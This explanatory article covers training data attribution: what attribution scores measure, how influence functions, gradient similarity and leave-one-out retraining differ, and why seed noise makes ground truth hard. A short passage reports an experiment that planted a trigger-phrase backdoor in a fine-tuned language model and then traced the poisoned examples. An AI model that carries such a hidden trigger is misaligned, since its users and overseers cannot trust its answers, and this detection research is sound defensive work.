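# Data attribution in machine learning: what it can and cannot tell us about which training examples drive a model's behaviour

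## What a training data attribution score is and what it is wanted for

Training data attribution methods score training examples by how much each one contributed to something a trained model does. If a photo classifier labels a clownfish as a fish, or a language model names the wrong capital, an attribution method gives each training photograph or document a score for its contribution to that answer. People want these scores so they can correct labels, choose data, trace unwanted behaviour, understand how a model handles inputs it never saw in training, and pay the creators whose work went into it. Some uses need only a ranking of the examples most likely responsible, others need the size of each example's effect, and payment needs shares that add up to the whole.

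### The terms, and a model small enough to check by hand

A machine learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. A training example is one item of the data used to set the parameters, such as an email labelled "spam" or a stretch of text. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example, so lower is better. The gradient measures how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. To train a model, a computer starts from some initial parameters, calculates the gradient on the training examples, moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

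A toy example can illustrate all of this. The training data are the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. The model has a single parameter, m, which it always outputs. Its loss on an example x is the squared error, (m − x)². Training starts at m = 0, and each step moves m against the gradient of the average loss by a quarter of that gradient. So m goes from 0 to 2, then 3, then 3.5, and approaches 4, the mean of the data. At m = 4, the slopes of the loss on the four examples are 6, 4, 2 and −12. These sum to zero, so further training would not change m. If the 10 is removed from the data, the same procedure approaches 2 instead.

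Scoring training examples requires a query, a measured behaviour and an intervention. The query is the input, or the input with its output, for which we want to explain the model's behaviour. The measured behaviour is a number computed from the model on that query. It is usually the loss, though *Concept Influence* (2026) allows any quantity that is differentiable with respect to the parameters. The intervention is an imagined change to the training data, such as removing an example. The counterfactual model is the one that training would have produced after that change.

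An attribution score is then a number for each pair of training example and query. For any one query, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, put it formally, a method returns a list of real numbers, one per training example. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, write out the version on which the field has concentrated:

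score = loss on the query after training without the example − loss on the query after training on everything

In the toy case, a query is a new number that the model should have given as its answer. The table gives the scores for two queries, 2 and 10, on which the full model has losses of 4 and 36.

| Example removed | Model then learns | Change in the model's answer | Score for the query 2 | Score for the query 10 |
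|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | +5 | −11 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +3.11 | −7.56 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +1.44 | −3.89 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | −4 | +28 |

Including the 10 in training makes the model worse on one query and much better on the other, so it makes little sense to call a training example influential without naming the query. On a third query, 3, the full model answers 4 and the model trained without the 10 answers 2. Both answers are off by 1, so the loss is the same and the 10 gets a score of zero, although removing it halves the model's answer. A zero score therefore means that this measurement on this query did not change, even though the example may have changed the model a good deal.

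The meaning of a score's sign also depends on the convention. In the formula above, a positive score marks a helpful example, because removing it raises the loss. Zhu and Cangelosi score the effect of giving an example slightly more weight, so a positive score marks a harmful example. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common reading, in which positive scores mark examples that reinforce the behaviour, negative scores mark those that oppose it, and the absolute value gives the strength of the effect. Under this reading, if the behaviour is a mistake, a developer would want to remove the examples with positive scores.

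Other kinds of explanation also start from a model's output but score something other than training examples. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han et al., 2025) compares data attribution with feature attribution, which scores parts of the input such as pixels or words, and component attribution, which scores parts of the model such as neurons or layers. The techniques overlap heavily, but feature and component attribution take the trained model as given, while data attribution concerns how training shaped it.

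### From outliers to neural networks

The question is older than machine learning. Robust statistics is the study of which estimates remain reliable when some of the data are bad, and its practitioners needed a way to express how much one observation can change a result. Changing the 10 in the toy data to 1,000 raises the mean from 4 to 251.5 but leaves the median at 2.5. Frank Hampel's influence function, which he set out in a 1974 article, describes how a tiny amount of contamination at a given point affects an estimate. In 1977 R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure of how much deleting one observation changes a fitted regression. Statisticians used such measures to find data points worth checking.

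Early work on influence used datasets that were tiny by present standards. A classic 1980 paper by Cook and Sanford Weisberg worked with 24 observations and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions into mainstream machine learning, with experiments that included 55,000 images of handwritten digits. Retraining a model once for every example is impractical at that scale, so Koh and Liang estimated the effect of removing an example from gradients and the curvature of the loss. They also traced single predictions back to the training data, whereas Cook's measure summarises the shift in a whole fitted regression.

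### What each use requires of a score

Finding wrong labels is the least demanding use of attribution scores because only their order matters. Koh and Liang took 4,147 training emails, flipped the spam label on a random tenth of them, and simulated a person who works down a list and corrects each flipped label. They ordered the list by each email's estimated effect on the model's loss on that same email, so every example served as its own query. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than going through the emails at random or by highest training loss. In the toy data, the 10 has the largest effect on the model's answer, followed by 1, 2 and 3. If the 10 were a 7, removing it would move the answer by 1.25 instead of 2, but a person looking for typing errors would still check the numbers in the same order.

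An example at the top of the list may still be correct. The 10 could be a slip for 1.0 or an accurate measurement. Koh and Liang's hospital experiment also shows this. They trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission, after deliberately removing 20 of the 24 children, all 20 of whom had not been readmitted. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. Inspecting the parameters did not expose the problem, since 14 of the 127 input features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child, but attribution did. For a child the model misclassified, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example. Three of them pushed the model towards the error, although their labels were correct. The problem came from removing the other 20 children, who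 had no scores because they were not in the training data. The size of the gap was informative as well as the order, because it showed how heavily the prediction depended on four patients.

What developers want to see is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, none of whom had heard of training data attribution, and concluded that debugging was its most promising use. They then gave 31 model developers a mock debugging tool for a bird classifier and a credit scorer. The developers could define an example's relevance by the effect of removing it, changing its label, or giving it ten times the weight. They showed no statistically significant preference among these options, though with only 31 people this is weak evidence that no preference exists. They clearly preferred seeing ten examples to seeing one, whereas the literature centres on the effect of removing a single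 example.

Attribution scores must meet stricter requirements when they are used to choose training data, and those requirements depend on the selection rule. Deng and colleagues describe three common rules. Keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples requires only that the scores rank examples correctly. Keeping every example above a threshold also requires the threshold to be in the right place, typically where examples turn from helpful to harmful. Weighting examples by their scores requires the sizes of the scores to be accurate, because an error in a score becomes an error in the training mix. All three rules assume that one can judge examples more or less independently of each other. Scores also come from a trained model, and training on all the data to decide which data to train on defeats the purpose, so developers often compute the scores on a small stand-in model.

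Even exact attribution scores describe only a training run that has already happened. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out that text which helped a model acquire an ability may add little once the model has it, and that other text may become useful only after the model has learned what that text builds on. They therefore treat which data contributed and which data would help next as questions that need separate evidence. This seems right, and it rules out simply training a model on more of whatever scored highest.

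Auditing usually starts from a small set of queries that show the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic or unsafe replies. The auditor scores the training data against them and treats the highest-scoring examples as responsible. A ranking alone is not enough for removing the behaviour, because the top examples can account for very little of it and the ranking does not show how much. Matlin and colleagues describe a case with a small language model where dropping the top-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half of all the documents cut it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

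A researcher who wants to understand how a model generalises is less interested in the highest-scoring examples than in the pattern of scores across the whole dataset, including which are positive and which are negative. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained on 900 images of dogs and 900 of fish. One was a support vector machine working on raw pixels, and the other was a neural network of which they retrained only the top layer. Both classified the same test image of a fish correctly, so accuracy on that image could not distinguish them, but their influence scores differed. For the support vector machine, influence faded with distance in pixels, and nearby fish mostly helped while nearby dogs mostly hurt, as one would expect from a model that compares pixels. For the network, distance mattered much less, and some of the most helpful training images were dogs. The comparison used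 only one test image, so it illustrates this use of attribution better than it supports any general claim about neural networks.

Crediting creators is the most demanding use, and the music industry is already investing in it. In July 2026 SOCAN, the Canadian society that collects royalties for more than 200,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, signed a partnership with a start-up called Musical AI. The firm reports which works influenced a generated track, and these reports can feed into licensing and royalty calculations, according to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026). ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) reports that Warner bought Sureel, another attribution company, in June 2026.

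The shares of a payment have to sum to the whole, and removal effects generally do not. In the toy case, the four changes in the model's answer are +1, +0.67, +0.33 and −2, which sum to zero, so they can't be used to divide a payment. Deng and colleagues note that most influence-function methods produce scores that don't sum to the whole. Data Shapley, a method from game theory, guarantees that they do by averaging what an example adds to every possible subset of the other data. The number of subsets doubles with each new example, so in practice these scores too have to be estimated. Payment also gives people a motive to inflate their own scores, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) observes that the literature has rarely considered participants who do so.

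Even perfect shares would not settle who deserves what. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which proposes an attribution method for image generators, warns that scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation. Matlin and colleagues add that a measured contribution never amounts to permission to train on contested data. Some tools for credit do not measure contribution at all. In *AI-tribution*, Barnett, Pruyne and colleagues (2026) built an interface that shows users of a music generator the training songs most similar to what they have just made. The 26 people who tried it were overwhelmingly positive. Such a list may serve a musician looking for influences to cite, but a song can closely resemble the output even if removing that song from the training data would not have changed the output.

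## Different meanings of "this example drove the output"

Suppose a language model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres, and an attribution tool ranks one web page from the training data first for that answer. The claim that this page "drove" the answer could mean any of four things:

- A model trained without the page would have answered differently.
- The page resembles the answer, for instance because it uses the same words.
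- The page is evidence for the answer, because it states or implies what the answer says.
- The page's author deserves some of the credit for the answer.

Any of these can be true while another is false.

### Effect, resemblance, evidence and credit

Researchers use "attribution" both for finding the training data that affected an output and for finding sources that support it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call these contributive and corroborative attribution. A contributive source has to be in the training data, because the test is what a model trained without it would do. A corroborative source can come from anywhere, including a page published after training, and it supports the same statement whichever model produced it. A lawyer who drafts a rental contract with a language model may need corroborative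 sources to check whether the contract complies with local law, and contributive sources to check whether the model borrowed its clauses from contracts written for another country.

A training example can support an answer without sharing its wording. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, a page that gives the radius as 1,737.5 kilometres supports that answer, while a page that gives the diameter as 3,745 kilometres contradicts it in almost the same words. Matching words also prove little about whether an example affected the output. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches the full training data of the OLMo language models, trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and shows where parts of an output occur word for word. A match proves that the words were in the training data, but the model might have written them without that text.

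In the toy model that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, resemblance and effect rank the training examples in opposite orders. The 3 is closest to the model's answer of 4, but removing it changes the answer least, while the 10 is furthest away and removing it changes the answer most.

In language models, the text that supports a fact can also differ from the text that leads the model to state it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed the sentences supporting facts that a small model had learned from Wikipedia. After they retrained the model, its accuracy on well-covered facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Conversely, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that some of the documents that attribution methods rank highest teach the general form of an answer, so a page about Berlin could help a model name the capital of France.

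Credit depends on more than any of these meanings. If fifty websites copy a newspaper's scoop, removing the original article from the training data may change nothing, although most people would credit the reporter. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) point out that a newsworthy claim needs a source but "grass is green" does not. Creators also want different things. A blanket licence can pay writers without any attribution scores, but a writer who is building a reputation needs to be named. Wührl and colleagues conclude that no single technical solution can serve everyone, and that creators, users and companies will have to negotiate the rules for each use.

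A model's output can come to resemble some training texts more closely while their share of the top attribution scores falls. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, trained a small language model on 20 out-of-copyright books and treated the writers of 15 of them as if they were owed money. At each sampled point in the generated text, they split the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples. They then trained the model further on the 15 books while making it unlearn the other five. Under TRAK, an attribution method based on gradients, the 15 writers' share fell by 62.5%. But a separate language model, acting as judge, matched the generated text to the right book 82% of the time, up from 67%. Keating and colleagues' explanation is that gradients shrink on text the model has learned well and grow on text it has been made to forget.

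With LoGra, another gradient method, the authors' share fell by only 16.7%. The model also became worse at predicting unseen passages from the authors' books, with accuracy falling from 68% to 48%, so it lost some of what it had learned from them. The comparison was between scores and style, so it doesn't show whether the authors' actual effect on the model fell too. Measuring that would require retraining without their books.

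### The three choices behind a counterfactual claim

"The output would have differed without this example" sounds precise, but it leaves a good deal open. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that a claim about influence is incomplete until someone has made three choices. The first two are the measured behaviour, B, and the intervention on the training data. The other is the counterfactual training process, which turns the intervention into a new model. It could be retraining from scratch, some further training of the existing model, or a single gradient step. The influence of example k on query q is then an expected difference:

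I(q, k) = E[ B(q; θₖ) − B(q; θ) ]

θ denotes the trained model's parameters, and θₖ denotes the counterfactual model's. E is the average over the randomness of training, since two runs on the same data can produce different models. A positive value means the intervention raises the measured behaviour.

Changing one of these choices can reverse a conclusion even when every number is exact. In the toy model, removing the 10 leaves the loss on the query 3 unchanged, so the 10 ranks last of the four examples. If we instead give each example 10% more weight, one at a time, the 10 ranks first. Its extra weight raises the answer to 4.15 and the loss by 0.31, more than twice the change in loss that any other example causes.

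Li and colleagues classify the common methods by the choices they imply:

| Method | Measured behaviour | Intervention | Counterfactual training process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Model's output on the query | Add a loss term that raises the output on the training input | One gradient step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | One gradient step |
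| Trajectory methods, such as TracIn | Loss on the query | Give the example more weight | Effects added up along the training run |
| Influence functions | Loss on the query | Give the example infinitesimally more weight | Re-optimise near the trained model |
| Leave-one-out | Any behaviour on the query | Remove the example | Retrain |

Feature similarity compares a model's internal representations of a training input and a query, without retraining. Li and colleagues fit it into the table by constructing a case in which they freeze all but the model's last layer, then take one step that raises the output on the training input, whatever its label. The output on the query then changes by exactly the similarity of the two representations times the step size.

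Gradient similarity also takes into account how training on the example would change the model. If one gradient step on an example lowers the loss on the query, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. Influence functions also account for the rest of the training data, by estimating how the model would change if it were re-optimised on the full dataset with that example weighted slightly differently.

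The training process needs a more detailed description when a model's behaviour determines its later training data, as in reinforcement learning. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, considers a learner that chooses between two options, learns from the reward and chooses again. One way to find the effect of the first reward is to stop the learner from updating on it and replay the second round exactly as it happened. Another is to let the altered learner make its own second choice and learn from the reward it gets. Rege gives an example where the two methods produce effects with opposite signs, so the same experience counts as helpful under one and harmful under the other.

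### Loss, logit or margin

For a classifier, there are several alternatives to measuring the loss, and the choice can change whether an intervention appears to help or hurt. The classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Suppose the logits for a photograph of a fish are 5 for fish, 3 for dog and 1 for cat, which makes the probability of fish 87%. An intervention then raises fish to 6 and dog to 5. The logit for fish is higher, but the hard margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, has dropped from 2 to 1. The probability of fish has also dropped, to 73%, so the loss is higher.

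The hard margin depends only on the strongest rival. If only cat changes, from 1 to 2.9, fish still leads dog by 2, but its probability falls to about 80%. The soft margin, which is the log-odds of the right class, log(p / (1 − p)), takes every rival into account and rises exactly when the loss falls. Exact rankings by loss and by soft margin agree once the sign is adjusted, because all the examples are compared with the same trained model and only the order of the end results matters. The scores still differ in size, which would matter if they were used to set payments.

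The equivalence can fail when there are many tokens. Apart from the sign, the gradient of a token's loss is the gradient of its log-odds multiplied by (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the token. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore gets a hundredth of the weight it would have under log-odds. This may help explain why, in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, TRAK became much better at finding documents that mattered when the measure was changed from loss to negative log-odds. Removing the documents it selected with log-odds lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 32 percentage points more than removing those it selected with loss.

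None of these measures captures meaning. If removing a page changed the model's answer about the moon to "3,475,000 metres", the loss on the original wording would change even though the meaning would not. Worledge and colleagues therefore propose counting a source as contributive only if the counterfactual answer no longer supports the original claim. The page would count if the answer became "at least 3,000 kilometres". For broad traits such as flattery, the loss on a single reply tends to favour training text with similar wording, so *Concept Influence* instead uses the activity of a direction inside the model that represents the trait.

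### What happens when one choice changes

To separate these choices from estimation errors, Li and colleagues needed a model whose counterfactuals they could compute accurately. They used regularised logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing. The training loss for this kind of model has a single lowest point, so retraining on the same data always gives the same model. They trained on 20,000 images, ranked 1,000 of them for each of 1,000 queries, and changed one choice at a time. They also ran a smaller check with a neural network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs of animals and vehicles.

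They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.

| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Tau, logistic regression | Tau, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Measured behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
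| Measured behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Training process | One step and re-optimisation | 0.043 | 0.058 |

Taking five steps instead of one barely changes the ranking of training examples. In the logistic regression, replacing removal with a very small change of weight also barely changes it, with tau reaching 0.980 at the smallest weight tried. But measuring the logit instead of the loss reverses the order of about 30% of pairs.

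Re-optimisation produces a ranking almost unrelated to the single-step one. A single step moves the model in the direction the example pushes it. Re-optimisation also accounts for the other examples, so the model moves mostly in directions that they constrain only weakly. This comparison is slightly less clean than the others because the re-optimisation formula included damping, a constant added for numerical stability.

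In the neural network, removing an example and giving it an extra weight of 0.001 produced scores of the same sign for only 5% of examples, when chance would give about half. One possible reason is that the network had not finished learning. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, note that when training stops early, much of the change after removing an example comes from training for longer. That change would be similar whether one removed an example or gave it more weight, whereas the real effects should be opposite. If so, part of the disagreement has little to do with the examples themselves.

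### A different quantity, or a bad estimate of the same one

A method can also estimate the right quantity badly. In the toy model, one step of size 0.01 on the 10 moves the answer to the query 2 from 4 to 4.12 and raises the loss on that query by 0.494. Gradient similarity predicts a rise of 0.48, which is close. With a step of 0.1, the loss rises by 6.24, but the prediction is only 4.8. The prediction grows in proportion to the step size, while the loss rises faster. If we measured the answer instead of the loss, the prediction would be exact at both step sizes, because the answer moves in proportion to the step.

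Li and colleagues found the same pattern in their logistic regression. When they measured the loss or hard margin, estimated rankings matched the exact ones less closely as the steps grew. The two stayed close for the logit, which is linear in that model's parameters. Influence-function rankings also got worse as the change in weight grew.

More computation or a better approximation can bring an estimate closer to its target, but neither will make a ranking of examples by the effect of removing them match a ranking by the effect of reweighting them if the exact rankings differ. If two methods have the same target and still disagree, at least one is wrong, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

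### Tests on wrong labels and language models

Li and colleagues also ran tests on tasks where retraining for every example would take too much computation. They gave wrong labels to a fifth of 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a network on the full set. They then ranked the photographs by how much each was estimated to harm predictions on 5,000 others with verified labels, removed the worst tenth of each ranking, and retrained.

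| Method | Measured behaviour | Wrong labels in the top tenth | Change in test accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Loss | 54% | +1.1 |
| TracIn | Logit | 83% | +3.2 |
| TracIn | Hard margin | 70% | +2.2 |
| Influence functions | Loss | 65% | +1.4 |
| Influence functions | Logit | 49% | +0.1 |
| Influence functions | Hard margin | 78% | +2.2 |
| Random choice | None | 20% | −1.7 |

The logit was the best measure for TracIn and the worst for influence functions, and the usual default, loss, was best for neither.

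They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions with explanations. In 500 examples the answer was wrong, and in another 500 the explanation belonged to a different question. They scored each ranking of the training examples by average precision, which is 1 if all the examples with the chosen error come first and about 0.1 if the order is random. For wrong answers, rankings based on the answer's logit or margin scored 0.64 to 0.94, while rankings based on the loss on the explanation scored 0.11 to 0.13. For wrong explanations, rankings based on the explanation loss scored higher. Gradient similarity scored 0.60 with that loss and 0.24 with the answer margin.

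In a second experiment, the researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the model answer wrongly when a trigger phrase appeared in a particular context. The backdoor worked on 81% of attempts. Removing the 500 examples that TracIn ranked as most influential on the answer's logit cut this to 5%, as low as removing all 500 poisoned examples did. When TracIn ranked examples by their influence on the explanation loss instead, the backdoor still worked 80% of the time after the removal. If the query lacked the trigger, or if the target was the correct answer, the researchers could not reliably find the poisoned examples with any of the measured behaviours.

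Similarity between a model's representations can become a good influence score if it also accounts for effects on the model's output. For wrong answers, similarity alone scored 0.10, no better than chance. When Li and colleagues weighted it by how training on each example would push the model's output and by which change in output would alter the behaviour on the query, the score rose to as much as 0.98. In the layers where this worked, adding only one of the two weights did not help.

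### Is the disagreement just approximation error?

These methods can disagree even when computed exactly, because they measure different effects. In the logistic regression, rankings by loss and by logit disagreed although both were exact. Bae and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for neural networks. Across tasks including image classification and language modelling, most of the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining came from differences in what was being estimated. For most of the networks, the estimation errors were at least ten times smaller than those differences. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) likewise finds that influence functions can predict the effect of brief fine-tuning, but not of retraining in general.

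Still, the choice of target behaviour doesn't seem to explain all the results of the practical tests, because the best target for finding wrong labels differed between TracIn and influence functions. The two methods also assume different training processes and make different approximations, and without exact counterfactuals nobody can say how much each factor contributes.

There is also a risk of excusing a bad estimate because it correctly answers a different question. In the constructed case, feature similarity scores are exact for a single step on an artificial loss, but this doesn't help a developer who wants to know what removing a document would do. The fair test is to decide first which behaviour, intervention and training process matter for the task, and then compare the scores with counterfactual models built to match.

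## Leave-one-out retraining as the ground truth

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in a model's measured behaviour when it is retrained on the full dataset minus that example. Researchers treat this effect as the ground truth because it needs no approximation. But *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out that the definition assumes deterministic training. Neural networks trained twice on the same data usually differ.

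The toy model that learns the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 has not had this problem so far, because it calculates the gradient on all four numbers at once and always approaches 4. Neural networks usually learn from small batches of examples in random order. The toy model can imitate this by training on one number at a time, in a single pass from m = 0, with the same step size as before. Each step then moves m halfway towards the current number.

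| Order of the numbers | Answer with all four | Answer without the 3 | Effect of removing the 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 6.06 | 5.63 | −0.44 |
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 2.00 | 2.25 | +0.25 |
| Average of all 24 orders | 3.75 | 3.79 | +0.04 |

Removing the 3 lowers the answer in one order and raises it in the other. If someone trained the full model in the first order and the reduced model in the reverse order, the answer would fall by 3.81. They might attribute this to removing the 3, although nearly all of the fall comes from the change in order.

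Neural network training has further sources of randomness. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists the initial parameters, the order of the batches, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A program usually generates all of these from a starting number called a seed.

### The expected effect and paired runs

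The usual remedy is to average over seeds. This gives the expected leave-one-out effect, which is the mean behaviour of models trained without the example minus the mean behaviour of models trained with it. For the 3 in the toy model, this is +0.04 (last row of the table). Although this average is positive, removing the 3 lowers the answer in 14 of the 24 orders. The full model's answers also vary between orders with a standard deviation of 1.37, more than thirty times the expected effect.

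Researchers can reduce this noise by using the same seed and batch order to train the models with and without the example. Random variation that affects both runs in a pair then largely cancels when one result is subtracted from the other. The expected effect stays the same, because the difference between two averages doesn't depend on how the runs are paired. In the toy model, the effect of removing the 3 has a standard deviation of 1.91 if the two runs' orders are drawn separately, and 0.47 if they share one.

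Training both models with the same seed does not always isolate the effect of removing an example. If a program deletes the example and then fills the batches from the shortened list, every later example moves up one place and the remaining batches all change. Leaving a gap where the example was avoids this. Even then, the two models differ after the first update that uses the example, and later training can amplify that difference.

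A calculation shows how many runs the average might need. Suppose the measured behaviour varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing an example changes it by 0.001. We want a test that detects the effect 80% of the time, and that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no effect. With separate seeds, the standard formula gives

runs per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 / 0.001)² ≈ 39,200

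where an arm is the set of runs with the example or the set without it. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, the number falls by a factor of ten.

| Size of the effect | Separate seeds, runs per arm | Pairs needed at correlation 0.9 | Pairs needed at correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 39,200 | 3,920 | 392 |
| 0.01 | 392 | 39 | 4 |

If the noise is normally distributed, one comparison between separate runs gets the direction of the smaller effect right 50.6% of the time, and one pair of runs whose noise has a correlation of 0.9 gets it right 51.8% of the time. Neither is much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

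We can reuse the same models for any number of queries, and the same full-data runs for every example. But each example needs its own set of runs that leave it out, so testing 50,000 examples at 3,920 pairs each would take about 196 million training runs. The figures of 0.05 and 0.001 are illustrative. The required number of runs grows with the square of the ratio of the first to the second, so examples with large effects need far fewer runs than typical ones.

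### How noisy the effects are in practice

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested whether exact leave-one-out effects stay the same when the random seed changes. They trained small image classifiers on 1,000 handwritten 0s and 1s, and on about 800 handwritten As and Bs. For each of 200 test images, they measured the effect of removing each training image, using the same initial parameters with and without it. Then they repeated this with a different seed and correlated the two sets of effects. They also compared two averages of these effects, each over 20 models with different initial parameters and data orders.

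| What differed between the two sets | Correlation, digits | Correlation, letters | Shared top tenth, digits | Shared top tenth, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial parameters | 0.04 | 0.01 | 19% | 12% |
| Order of the data | 0.11 | 0.00 | 17% | 10% |
| Seeds behind two 20-model averages | 0.60 | 0.01 | 26% | 10% |

Two random rankings would share 10% of their top tenth. Averaging therefore helped with the digits but not with the letters. The run-count calculation makes this less surprising, since 20 models are very few. The classifiers were also at least 95% accurate, so removing one image probably barely changed the loss on most queries.

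K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out effects are a poor standard for judging attribution methods, and proposed testing whether the methods find deliberately poisoned examples instead. In their experiments, several gradient-based scores were much more repeatable than leave-one-out effects. The cosine similarity between gradients, for instance, had a correlation of 0.96 across different initial parameters on both datasets. But repeatability doesn't show that a method is accurate, since ranking the examples alphabetically would also give the same result every time.

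Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, treated each effect as a random variable and tested whether its average could be distinguished from noise. They used 150 digit images and 500 CIFAR-10 photographs, few enough to study every combination of training and test image. They trained ten models on each training set, with or without a given image, and kept the last five saved versions of each model. For every combination, they then calculated a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce an average effect at least as large as the one observed.

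The mean p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs when the initial parameters varied, but 0.025 and 0.487 when only the batch order varied, so initialisation was the larger source of noise. Larger models were also noisier. For the digits, with fixed initial parameters, the mean p-value rose from 0.025 with a two-layer network to 0.370 with three layers and 0.786 with a partly retrained vision transformer, a more complex kind of image model.

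These p-values are better for comparing conditions than for judging any one of them. If no example had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5, but several of the reported averages are higher. This may be because Nguyen, Seo and Oh calculated the noise by comparing every run that included the example with every run that didn't, which discards the benefit of shared seeds. They also found a few pairs of training and test images with consistently low noise, and recommended trusting attribution scores only for those pairs.

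Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, drew a more optimistic conclusion: "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy." They trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete, then removed single examples and retrained. They predicted the outcomes using unrolled differentiation, which calculates an example's effect by differentiating through the steps of the training run. In individual runs, the predicted and actual outcomes were almost uncorrelated. The correlation rose as they averaged both over more seeds, approaching 90% with hundreds of seeds, even though the full and reduced models used separate seeds. The experiment shows that small leave-one-out effects can be real and predictable, at least for a small network on a simple task.

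Li, Le and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for a language model. In *LoRIF*, they proposed a more efficient way to store and compare gradients and checked it by retraining. They took 1,024 training passages from Wikipedia articles and chose 50 of them at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) once on all the passages and once with each chosen passage left out in turn, for a total of 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs.

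Runs with the same seed shared their initial parameters and batches. Removing a passage reduced its batch from eight passages to seven and left the other batches unchanged. The researchers turned off dropout and used deterministic algorithms so that any remaining differences between runs with the same seed would come from the removal. For each removed passage and each of 487 queries, they averaged the change in loss over the 50 seeds.

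For each query, the 50 passages were ranked by the measured effect of removing each one and by attribution score. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.397 for LoRIF (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGra, the gradient method LoRIF builds on (95% interval 0.353 to 0.377). The scores therefore contained information about the effects of removing single passages, but they were far from reproducing the measured ranking.

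It is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to the methods. The measured effects are averages over 50 seeds and still contain noise, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect method. Comparing the effects from 25 of the seeds with those from the other 25 would help to estimate the highest correlation a method could reach. The intervals account for the choice of queries, but not for the choice of passages or seeds. Each passage was also about a thousandth of the training data, a much larger share than any one document has in the training data of a modern language model.

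### Many models trained on random subsets

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimates how much each training image changes the probability that a model classifies a given test image correctly. Estimating this directly for 50,000 images, with a standard deviation of 0.1, would take about five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the training images, so that every run provided information about every image. They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on the much larger ImageNet.

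With 4,000 models, about 2,800 have seen any given image and 1,200 have not. The estimate of its influence is a difference between two proportions:

influence = share of models correct on the query, among those trained with the image − share correct among those trained without it

A positive value therefore means the image helps. The same 4,000 models supply both groups for every image, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow with the dataset. Each estimate has a standard error of at most about 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an image that raises the probability of a correct answer by 15 points, but not one that raises it by a tenth of a point.

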